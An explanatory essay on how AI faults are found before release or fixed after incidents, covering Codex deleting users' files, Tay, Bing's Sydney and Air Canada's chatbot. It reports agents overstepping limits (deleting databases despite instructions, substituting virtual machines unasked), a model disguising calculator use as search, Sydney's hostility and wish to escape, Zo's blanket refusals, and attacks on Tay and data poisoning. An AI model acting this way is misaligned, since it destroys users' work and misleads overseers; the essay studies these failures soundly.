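# Fixing AI failures after incidents versus finding them before release

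## Finding faults before release and after an incident

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn about some faults before release, when their staff and outside researchers look for them, and about others afterwards, when users run into them. Microsoft, for example, reined in its Tay and Bing chatbots only after the public had seen them misbehave, and a customer's complaint exposed the bad advice given by Air Canada's customer service bot.

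Developers may well fix AI products that invent facts or destroy people's work, whether or not anyone studies future failures, because they would otherwise lose customers. But a developer can respond to every complaint and still be too late to prevent the first customers' losses. We therefore need to find out both whether developers will fix faults because unreliable AI sells badly and whether they will do so before anyone is harmed.

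Customers do seem to care about reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. Yet when the Princeton researchers tested 15 models on two sets of standard tasks, they found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had climbed. The paper is about AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line so that they can act as well as answer.

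They take their notion of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car making, and it has four parts:

- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64.
- Robustness: it keeps working when a tool times out or a user rephrases a request.
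- Predictability: its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety, in a narrow sense: its failures do limited damage. The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would otherwise look fine.

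### How developers build and change a chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and adjust the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on material chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others, based on human ratings or, for mathematics and code, automatic checks.

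Developers then turn the model into a product. They write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. They add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and set limits on the product, such as which folders an agent may access.

Some of these layers are much easier to change than others. Developers keep a model up to date by fine-tuning it further or changing what surrounds it, rather than by repeating pre-training. The system prompt is quick to edit, which is one reason OpenAI uses it for rules on when a model must ask for the user's confirmation, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that family of models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also roll it back to the earlier version, but a developer cannot recall weights it has published for download.

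### One fault, from research to the public

One simple fault is a coding agent deleting data that its user wanted to keep. This fault drew wide attention in July 2026, when OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6, wiped users' files. People could have found it, and to some extent did, at four points: research, pre-release evaluation, limited release and a public incident.

Anticipatory research is work meant to find, predict or prevent a type of failure before it causes an incident. Researchers studying deletions had plenty of material to start from. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live business database in 2025 although its instructions forbade it, and their safety measure can count destructive operations as violations. In December, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published the explanation for another case, in which Anthropic's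 agent Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. The agent had issued a single delete command that listed three project folders, followed by the symbol for the user's entire home directory.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while the models were working. OpenAI changed the reinforcement learning so that a simulated user made conflicting edits and the model earned a reward for leaving them alone. It also added instructions to clear up such conflicts with the user before continuing, and created the destructive actions evaluation to test whether the training had worked.

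Researchers see the fault at this point, and so can any developer who reads their work. The research takes time and computing power but doesn't require any user to lose a file, though part of the evidence came from incidents that had already harmed customers of Replit and Anthropic. Developers can still change anything about the next model.

A pre-release evaluation tests a model before the public can use it. OpenAI's destructive actions evaluation places a user's changes and data in a task and records whether the model overwrites them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 0.83. The shortfall therefore grew from 0.12 to 0.17, or by about two fifths, on tasks that OpenAI had designed to provoke the error. A combined measure, which also requires a correct solution, did not show the decline. Both models scored 0.44 on it because Sol solved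 a larger share of the tasks in which it left the user's data alone. OpenAI had also released earlier models with extra instructions cautioning against overwriting. For GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead, to give the model more autonomy, and this may explain part of the drop.

OpenAI also had evidence from a deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real conversations from an earlier model's use. Most of these conversations came from OpenAI employees working with coding agents. The simulation predicted that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. When OpenAI monitored employees already using Sol, it found a similar increase. One employee had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, which are computers that exist only in software. When Sol could not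 find them under the names given, it substituted three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them. OpenAI judged the absolute rates of such actions low and went ahead with the release.

Before release, the people who see a fault mostly work for the developer, which also bears most of the consequences, including delay, computing time and, in this case, perhaps an employee's lost work. The developer can still change the model's training, instructions or permissions, or hold the model back, but it may not have to. A test is launch-blocking if failing it stops a release, and in this case the lower score did not stop the release.

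Test environments can also leave out the systems that a failure would damage. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests AI customer service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. It can run a hundred of these conversations in under ten minutes. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But any tool that would change real records returns a made-up response, so the simulations don't test its side effects.

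**Limited release.** On 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) already warned that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, including by taking actions the user had not asked for. The card was public, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who did not yet have access to the model, picked out its "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions" as a practical worry in *GPT-5.6*.

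In a limited release, the partners see faults alongside the developer. They bear some of the harm, but they are few and have agreed to try an unfinished product. The developer can still adjust safeguards and instructions, or postpone the general release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made "many changes" before the wider launch (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). The card for the general release, however, contains the same warning about overreach, word for word.

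A limited release is a planned way to learn from failure, and a developer can limit what the product can do instead of who can use it. OpenAI first launched the cloud version of Codex without internet access, listened to users, and then let them turn on access for individual projects.

General release followed on 9 July, and within days developers reported lost files and databases. Matt Shumer, an AI investor, said the agent deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder during a cleanup task before he could stop it (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1671*). HOME is an environment variable, a named setting that stores the location of a user's home folder. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, the agent tried to set HOME to a temporary folder and deleted the real home folder by mistake (statement reprinted in Willison, 2026). This mostly happened when Codex had full access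 to the machine, with no automatic review and no sandbox (by default, a sandbox confines the agent's edits to the current project).

An incident is an event in which a deployed or tested AI system harms someone, or breaches its intended limits in the real world. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines the term more narrowly. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". The July deletions count as an incident under both definitions. The OECD's monitor classed them as one in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) because the harm had already happened.

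After release, users see the fault first and suffer the harm. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* pointed out that a bad chatbot answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, while an agent with permission to delete carries out the mistake itself. Users with backups could recover their files, and the developer can change the product for everyone else.

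A post-incident fix is a change that a developer makes to the model, the product or the company's procedures because of an incident. The Decoder reported that OpenAI began by steering users towards safer permission settings and promising further safeguards. The accounts of what it did later are second-hand. Renascence reports that OpenAI added a check on the target of each deletion command and closed a route by which Codex could enter full-access mode unintentionally. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* also reports an instruction not to reuse system variables and more reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. If these accounts are right, OpenAI worked on the instructions, the product limits and the model itself.

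### Why the line is not sharp

The date 9 July does not neatly separate prevention from repair. Sol's deletion of the wrong virtual machines was an incident, even though it happened inside the company before release. The wiped Mac of December 2025 was an incident for Anthropic, but OpenAI could learn from it without suffering an incident of its own.

A test that a developer writes after one failure can also prevent the next. The destructive actions evaluation began as a response to behaviour OpenAI had observed, and became a pre-release check on later models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes another fault, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The behaviour first emerged in GPT-5.1. OpenAI looked for it again in simulated use of GPT-5.6 and found none. Checking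 whether a fixed fault has returned is called regression testing.

However, such tests tend to be about as broad as the failure that prompted them. The destructive actions evaluation covers a user's changes and data inside a task. The July deletions began with a mistake about where a temporary folder was, and a model could do well on that evaluation and still make this mistake.

### Foreseeable and acted upon

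Whether a developer could have foreseen an incident is a separate question from whether it should have prevented it. After an incident, people often ask the first question and treat the answer as settling the second.

The July failure was easier to foresee in general terms than in its details. By the end of 2025, it was public knowledge that coding agents sometimes delete things they should not. In March 2026, a user reported in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that Codex with an earlier model and full access had removed files from the desktop and from other projects. This is one person's account, but it closely resembles the July failure. OpenAI's own simulation then pointed to more severe overreach in the new model. The specific mistake with HOME was less clearly foreseeable, although the stray home-directory symbol in the Claude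 Code case was a similar error.

Someone had to know about the HOME variable mistake before they could tell an agent not to reuse the variable, but they could have made every deletion command check its target knowing only that agents delete the wrong things. Not knowing the exact mechanism therefore explains why the first fix was missing in early July, but not why the second was.

Whether anyone had reason to act depends on the downsides of acting and of waiting, and on who bears them. OpenAI had acted to a degree by training against overwriting, building a test and making the sandbox the default. A defender of the company could add that many of the affected users had switched the protection off, and that guarding against every conceivable failure would make the product slow and overcautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem for governments as an "evidence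 dilemma", in which early action may be useless or harmful but waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

That defence is incomplete. The Decoder reported that OpenAI itself held that the deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode, and if Codex could enter that mode unintentionally, not every user had chosen the risk. OpenAI also wanted more autonomy from GPT-5.6, and an agent that stops to ask before each doubtful step is safer but less autonomous. Every customer would notice the added autonomy, while the losses would fall on a few, and mostly not on OpenAI. These incentives may have favoured going ahead, but that is an inference, since OpenAI's stated reason was that the rates were low.

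*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that, before a release, developers state the rates of misbehaviour they expect, and afterwards compare them with what users encounter. Publishing these forecasts would make it much easier to establish what a company had foreseen, but would give the company a reason to act only if high rates had consequences, such as a blocked launch, a lost contract or a bill for the damage.

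## How Microsoft corrected Tay and the Bing chatbot

Microsoft has twice had to correct a chatbot within days of opening it to the public. It took Tay offline in March 2016, and in February 2023 it limited the length of conversations with the chatbot in its Bing search engine. In both cases people had warned of trouble beforehand, though some warnings were much more specific than others.

### Tay

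Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote like a teenager and was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users. Peter Lee, then a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company wanted to see whether a similar chatbot would work in a very different culture. The company also expected Tay to improve as more people talked to it.

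Lee said Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions before releasing it on Twitter. He did not say what the filters blocked or which kinds of attack the testers tried.

Within hours Tay was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. Many of the people provoking it came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, according to Fortune (2016). The simplest trick was to tell Tay to repeat something offensive, which it did publicly from its own account. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users but ended up generating abuse of its own. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay about its taste in pop music, it replied with an obscene remark about Taylor Swift that the reporter hadn't asked for.

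Microsoft withdrew Tay about 16 hours after launch. Lee apologised that Friday, writing that a group of people had mounted a coordinated attack on a vulnerability in Tay. He said Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not say what the oversight was. The following week, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. The bot flooded its followers with repeated messages, and the company took it down again.

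Only part of the usual account, that Tay learned racism from Twitter, is established. Tay could copy a sentence on command without learning anything. It might also have stored what one user wrote and reused it with another, or drawn on material Microsoft had supplied before the launch. Microsoft's first statement attributed the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning, but neither that statement nor Lee's post explains what Tay stored or how soon one person's message could affect the reply to someone else. The remark about Taylor Swift came on launch day and could have come from users or from Microsoft's material. Without Microsoft's logs, outsiders can't say how much of the abuse Tay had picked up from its users.

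The right repair depended on the answer. If most of the abuse was copying, Microsoft could have quickly fixed most of the problem by removing Tay's ability to repeat phrases. If Tay had learned the abuse, the company would have had to delete what the bot had stored and then find a way to stop users from doing the same thing again. Taking Tay offline worked in either case, and Microsoft could do it before it knew the cause.

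### Zo, the cautious successor

Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo, on the messaging app Kik in December 2016 and later on other messaging services, so a bad reply would reach one person or a small group instead of everyone on Twitter. It also designed Zo to avoid politics and religion.

This made Zo less useful in ordinary conversation. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin wrote in Quartz in 2018 that Zo replied sympathetically when she said she sometimes got bullied, but declined to talk about religion when she said she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim. The restriction evidently depended on the word regardless of context, so it treated a person complaining of abuse much like a person committing it. It also sometimes failed. BuzzFeed News reported in 2017 that Zo had called the Quran very violent, the kind of remark the restriction was meant to prevent. Microsoft shut Zo down in 2019.

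### Whether Microsoft could have foreseen the attack on Tay

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), the computer scientists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argue that Microsoft should have expected Tay to behave in some way it hadn't anticipated, and reduced that risk before release. They don't claim that it should have foreseen the particular attack on Tay. They use "learning software" to mean any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions, and say its developer cannot be confident of knowing how it will behave. In 2008 the three had written that ignorance of an agent's eventual behaviour does not excuse the people who design or deploy it, and in 2011 that they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

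Security researchers had given a more concrete warning. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the mail it receives. They stuffed spam messages with ordinary words, so the filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and began to reject legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. Researchers call this poisoning the training data, and by 2016 they had studied it for about a decade. The parallel with Tay holds only to the extent that Tay learned from its users, because the tweets it copied required no poisoning.

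A defender of Microsoft could reply that the warning from Miller and colleagues is so general that it is hard to act on. Any new product might surprise its maker, and an engineer told to "expect the unexpected" would not have known to remove Tay's ability to repeat phrases. I think this objection has some merit when applied to the 2008 and 2011 papers.

Miller and colleagues also propose remedies that don't depend on knowing the attack in advance. Microsoft could have let Tay talk first to volunteers in a controlled setting. It could also have had people review the tweets before they went out, at least on the first day. The attackers would then have seen no result and might have concluded that Tay was immune.

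The number of tweets would not have ruled out human review. Press reports put Tay's output at more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute over 16 hours. At five seconds per tweet, eight or nine people reading at the same time could have kept up.

Miller and colleagues point out that nobody outside Microsoft knows whether its staff noticed the offensive tweets on their own or acted only after the public objected. If public objections prompted the shutdown, the 16 hours it took reflect how fast outrage spread on Twitter and are little evidence of how closely the company was watching.

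Lee accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the misuse of Tay. But he wrote that developers cannot fully predict how people will misuse such systems without learning from mistakes, and that they have to work with many people, often in public. Microsoft made much the same argument about Bing seven years later.

### Bing's hostile replies

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers were in more than 169 countries, and within days they were posting screenshots of belligerent replies. The Jakarta Post (2023) described exchanges in which the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and told a user who challenged it that they had "not been a good user". When the news agency AFP asked the chatbot about a report that it had claimed Microsoft spied on its employees, the chatbot dismissed the report as a smear campaign.

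The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*. Mollman (2023) recounts in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* that the chatbot called itself by an internal code name, Sydney, and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved Roose, and that his marriage was unhappy. The conversation left Roose "deeply unsettled".

Microsoft explained the chatbot's behavior in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the preview's first week. Of the testers, 71% had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, but in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not designed. Microsoft said this happened because very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model at times replies in the user's tone.

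Both causes make sense given how the product worked. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the model received the user's latest message, the recent conversation, a system prompt (or "metaprompt") and the top search results at each turn. As a conversation grows, earlier exchanges can take up more of that input, leaving the system prompt a smaller share. Language models continue a text in keeping with what came before, so once a conversation has turned quarrelsome or romantic, the most likely reply is more of the same. Each such reply then becomes part of the input for the next.

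### The turn limits

On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one message from the user and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. The company then relaxed the limits in steps:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 February | no limit | no limit |
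| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| about 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |

Microsoft executives announced the later steps on Twitter, and Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), Digital Trends (2023) and OnMSFT (2023) reported the announcements at the time.

Along with the caps, Microsoft added a counter, described in its release notes, that showed users how close they were to the limit, and it let them choose a "Precise", "Balanced" or "Creative" tone. The chatbot also began to end the conversation politely when someone asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

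A cap on turns changes which inputs reach the model but leaves its weights as they are. Suppose *s*(*k*) is the share of sessions that reach turn *k*, and *r*(*k*) is the probability that the reply at that turn is hostile. The expected number of hostile replies per session is then the sum of *s*(*k*) × *r*(*k*) over all turns. A five-turn limit sets *s*(*k*) to zero from the sixth turn onwards and leaves *r*(*k*) unchanged. If hostile replies are very rare in the first few turns and become more likely later, the cap removes most of them. But anyone who got the same model to turn 30 would be as likely as before to receive a hostile reply.

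For the same reason, the cap could do little about faults that appear in the first reply, such as invented facts. Some months later, The Verge found that Bing might have fewer outbursts in long conversations but still often got things wrong, according to an Ars Technica report reposted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre.

To show that few people would notice the five-turn cap, Microsoft said in its second post titled *The new Bing & Edge* that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. That 1% covers only conversations at least ten times as long as the new limit, or five times as long if Microsoft counted questions and replies as separate messages. It doesn't show how many conversations ran past the fifth turn and would therefore be interrupted by the cap. It also doesn't show how many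 had been at risk, because Microsoft had reported problems in conversations of 15 or more questions, and more conversations reach 15 questions than 50 messages. Even 1% is 10,000 in every million conversations, enough for a fault to become widely known.

People who ran into the limit complained. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* mentions a backlash on social media, and four days after imposing the cap, Microsoft promised to bring longer chats back. The company had written that week that people were using the chatbot for entertainment and general discovery, which it had not fully envisioned. A five-turn limit is not much of a problem for someone looking up a fact, but it largely rules out those uses.

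By 13 March the limit was 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had first reported problems. Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president in charge of consumer marketing, had attributed the previous increase to steady engineering progress on quality. That may well be right, and later reports of fewer outbursts are consistent with it. But Microsoft's announcements gave no rate of hostile replies before and after, so users could not tell how much the company had improved the chatbot and how much it had become willing to accept more risk.

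### What Microsoft had heard before the Bing launch

On 23 November 2022, about eleven weeks before the preview opened, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after she compared it to a robot named Sophia. When she warned that she might report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen to her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". The Star (2023) reported another complaint, in which a user asked how to give feedback and the bot replied that it did not learn from feedback because it was perfect and superior.

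In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, Matsakis (2023) also reports that another forum user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely, and that the customer service representative who answered seemed not to know which product the user meant. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, at first wrote that Microsoft had received "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind during the year Sydney had been running in several markets. He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed some complaints.

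Fortune could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were authentic, but they closely resemble what testers saw in February. She also posted them a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people would have known how to fake them convincingly. Microsoft has since taken down the forum, but Willison (2023) links to an archived copy of the thread.

It is less clear which model Gupta was talking to. Microsoft said in 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. If so, her complaint was about a predecessor and gave only indirect evidence about the new Bing. But *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a later book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, states that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety committee it shared with OpenAI. The *New Yorker* gave a similar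 account in April 2026, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, in which Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the breach "was kind of completely ignored". According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it.

Gupta's replies may not have come from GPT-4, since Microsoft had tested more than one model in India. But if they did, Microsoft had a report of the same fault in nearly the same product. The missed safety review also matters, because a joint committee that knew about the trial would have had reason to ask what its users were reporting.

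OpenAI also seems to have warned Microsoft directly. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against rushing the technology into Bing without further training. A leading concern was that the chatbot might give inaccurate or unhinged responses. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* and Ars Technica both rely on the *Journal*, so the account rests on a single report from unnamed sources. Those sources also said that ChatGPT's success had added to the hurry. OpenAI had commercial reasons to want a slower Bing release, though its warning turned out to be accurate.

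### Microsoft's case for learning in public

Microsoft's executives argued that no amount of internal testing would have been enough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that faults like the one Roose had encountered would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, later told *Wired* that the company had done a lot of work on safeguards before the launch, but that a developer has to align a model in the world and not in a simulation. In May 2023, as it widened access, Microsoft (2023) called real-world testing and feedback during the preview critical to its success.

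Microsoft tested the Bing chatbot before releasing it. Its staff and OpenAI's began trying to provoke harmful output from GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, before any safeguards were in place, and a separate team then attacked Bing itself. But a few dozen or even a few hundred testers will not think of everything that people in 169 countries do with a chatbot, and some of them chatted for two hours. Microsoft also opened Bing to a limited group first, which is the cautious way to learn from the public.

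However, Scott's claim is stronger than the evidence for it. The Bing team made a more modest claim in Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* when it raised the limits, writing that internal testing would not typically find long and intricate sessions. That describes how the testers had behaved. Roose needed no special equipment, and a tester could have kept talking for as long as he did.

Microsoft could even have automated this testing. By April 2023 it was using a system in which experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. Microsoft did not say whether it had this system before the launch or how long the simulated conversations ran. A developer can let such a program continue for 50 turns as easily as for five, but the templates must also cover the right kind of fault, and experts working from a list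 of harms such as violence and hate speech might not think to test for a declaration of love.

The Indian trial poses a harder problem for Microsoft's argument, because learning from public use requires someone to read what users report. The trial was public and exposed the fault outside the lab, as Scott and Nadella would have predicted, but the people who could have acted on the complaint did not see it. Matsakis forgives executives for missing a few forum posts, but not for being surprised that chatbots misbehave when provoked, given Tay and similar failures at other companies since. Scott himself had described Tay as a catalysing event that led Microsoft to set out to solve such problems.

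The Bing chatbot's failure was easier to foresee than Tay's. Nobody has produced a report of Tay misbehaving before its launch, although the general danger of letting strangers shape a bot's output was well known. Users had described the Bing chatbot's specific misbehaviour months before its launch, and OpenAI reportedly raised it as a concern.

### Withdrawal compared with restriction

Microsoft stopped Tay in about 16 hours but took ten days to cap Bing's conversations. This was partly because Tay's faults appeared in public tweets, while Bing's appeared in private chats and reached the company through feedback and screenshots. Microsoft also had much more to lose by switching Bing off, since Tay was an experiment and Bing was meant to win searches from Google when public interest was high.

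Restricting Bing's conversation length disrupted users less than withdrawing Tay. People who enjoyed Tay lost it entirely, whereas most Bing users could carry on as before, and the rest got longer conversations back within weeks. However, Microsoft had not yet shown that it had fixed the underlying fault in the product they were using. That was tolerable when the harm was an upsetting conversation. The restriction also depended on Microsoft being able to separate risky uses from others simply by counting turns. It had no such simple measure for Tay, since a user could get an abusive tweet out of the chatbot in a single exchange.

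Microsoft learned little from withdrawing Tay beyond what the attack had already exposed, because nobody was using it any more. With Bing, the company could raise the limit on conversation length gradually, watch the results and stop if the hostile replies came back. In the first weeks, however, every session ended after five or six turns, so Microsoft could no longer see from users' conversations whether the model still went wrong at turn 30, which was what it most needed to know. To find out before raising the limit, its staff had to hold long conversations themselves.

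## The Air Canada ruling and legal pressure to prevent errors

Tay and the Bing chatbot publicly embarrassed Microsoft. Air Canada's chatbot gave one customer a polite, plausible but wrong answer about a refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The sum was small, but the case bears on whether the law can make companies look for such errors before customers encounter them.

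### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

The facts come from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply also linked to an Air Canada web page that contradicted this, stating that the airline does not accept such requests after the trip.

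Moffatt booked the flight for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return flight for C$845.38. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and was still emailing the airline on 5 February 2023, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada also offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

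Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. It treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which a claimant must prove five things:

- The company owed the claimant a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate.
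- The claimant reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
- The claimant lost something as a result. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, but it did not explain why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, without submitting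 the relevant pages.

On 14 February 2024 Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. The damages were C$20 too low because Rivers made two C$10 errors in addition. The fares, taxes and charges listed in the decision give a loss of C$670.88.

The decision does not record whether Air Canada had corrected the chatbot in the year since its representative noted the problem. After the ruling, the airline told reporters that it would comply, considered the matter closed and had no further information, according to CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*. Rivers ordered only a payment, so Air Canada could comply fully without changing the chatbot's answer.

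The error was also easy to prevent. Air Canada had published the correct rule on the page the chatbot linked to, and someone comparing the chatbot's refund answers with that page would probably have noticed the contradiction.

### What the ruling leaves open

The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. In a message to a mailing list of lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem, though he expected many similar cases to follow.

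The chatbot may not have been AI in the current sense. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, in the Canadian legal publication National Magazine, reports an Air Canada spokesperson's statement that the chatbot dated from before generative AI became available. The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked, but if it did predate generative AI, a person probably wrote the wrong answer, and anyone reading through the stock replies could have found it. A language model is harder to check because it may answer the same question correctly ninety-nine times and wrongly the next.

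The tribunal heard no evidence about how Air Canada had tested the chatbot, which the airline might have used to show that it had been careful. The ruling shows companies that they may have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes, but not how much testing would count as reasonable care. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer quoted by National Magazine, asked whether following established standards would be a defence.

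It is also unclear who pays for a chatbot's errors when an airline buys the chatbot from an AI developer. Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator, told the magazine that Canadian courts had not yet decided whether the developer owes a duty of care to an airline customer it has no contract with. The developer would probably blame the airline for training the chatbot badly. Kirsten Thompson, another lawyer, compared this to an employer and a staffing agency blaming each other for a problematic temp.

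Companies can also respond to the threat of a lawsuit without making their chatbots more accurate. Ira Parghi, a lawyer interviewed by CTV News, suggested keeping bots away from subjects that are too complicated or depend too much on individual discretion. That prevents some errors but also some useful answers. Brent Arnold, another lawyer, said a company could avoid liability by prominently warning that it takes no responsibility for what its chatbot tells people, but then customers would have little reason to use the chatbot.

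### How the prospect of paying leads to care

A company that considers only its own costs will take precautions when they cost less than the payments it expects them to prevent. In an invented example, an airline's chatbot misleads 1,000 customers a year, and each loses $650. Checking the chatbot's answers to the most common questions would cost the airline $10,000 a year and prevent 500 of the errors. Checking every kind of answer would cost $100,000 a year and prevent 900. The table shows the airline's total yearly cost for checks and compensation.

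| Share of misled customers who claim | No checks | Common questions | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $650,000 | $335,000 | $165,000 |
| 10% | $65,000 | $42,500 | $106,500 |
| 2% | $13,000 | $16,500 | $101,300 |

If every misled customer claims, the airline saves the most money by checking all the answers. If one in ten claims, it saves the most by checking only the common questions, and if one in fifty does, by checking nothing. Customers lose the same amount per error in each case. In this example, the full check pays for itself only if more than about 35% of misled customers claim, and checking only the common questions does so only if more than about 3% claim.

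The true share for errors like Air Canada's is unknown but probably low. Moffatt kept a screenshot, wrote emails for months and waited 15 months for about C$650, and many people would have given up. Others might never have discovered that the chatbot caused their mistake.

Each claim costs a company more than the compensation, which somewhat strengthens the incentive to prevent errors. If the airline in the example spends another $1,350 on staff and legal work for each claim, the cheap check becomes worthwhile even when only one customer in fifty files a claim, but the full check does not. Bad publicity adds to the cost, and Sookman wondered whether Air Canada would have been better off settling. But a company can avoid the publicity by quietly paying the few customers who complain, and leave the error in place for everyone else.

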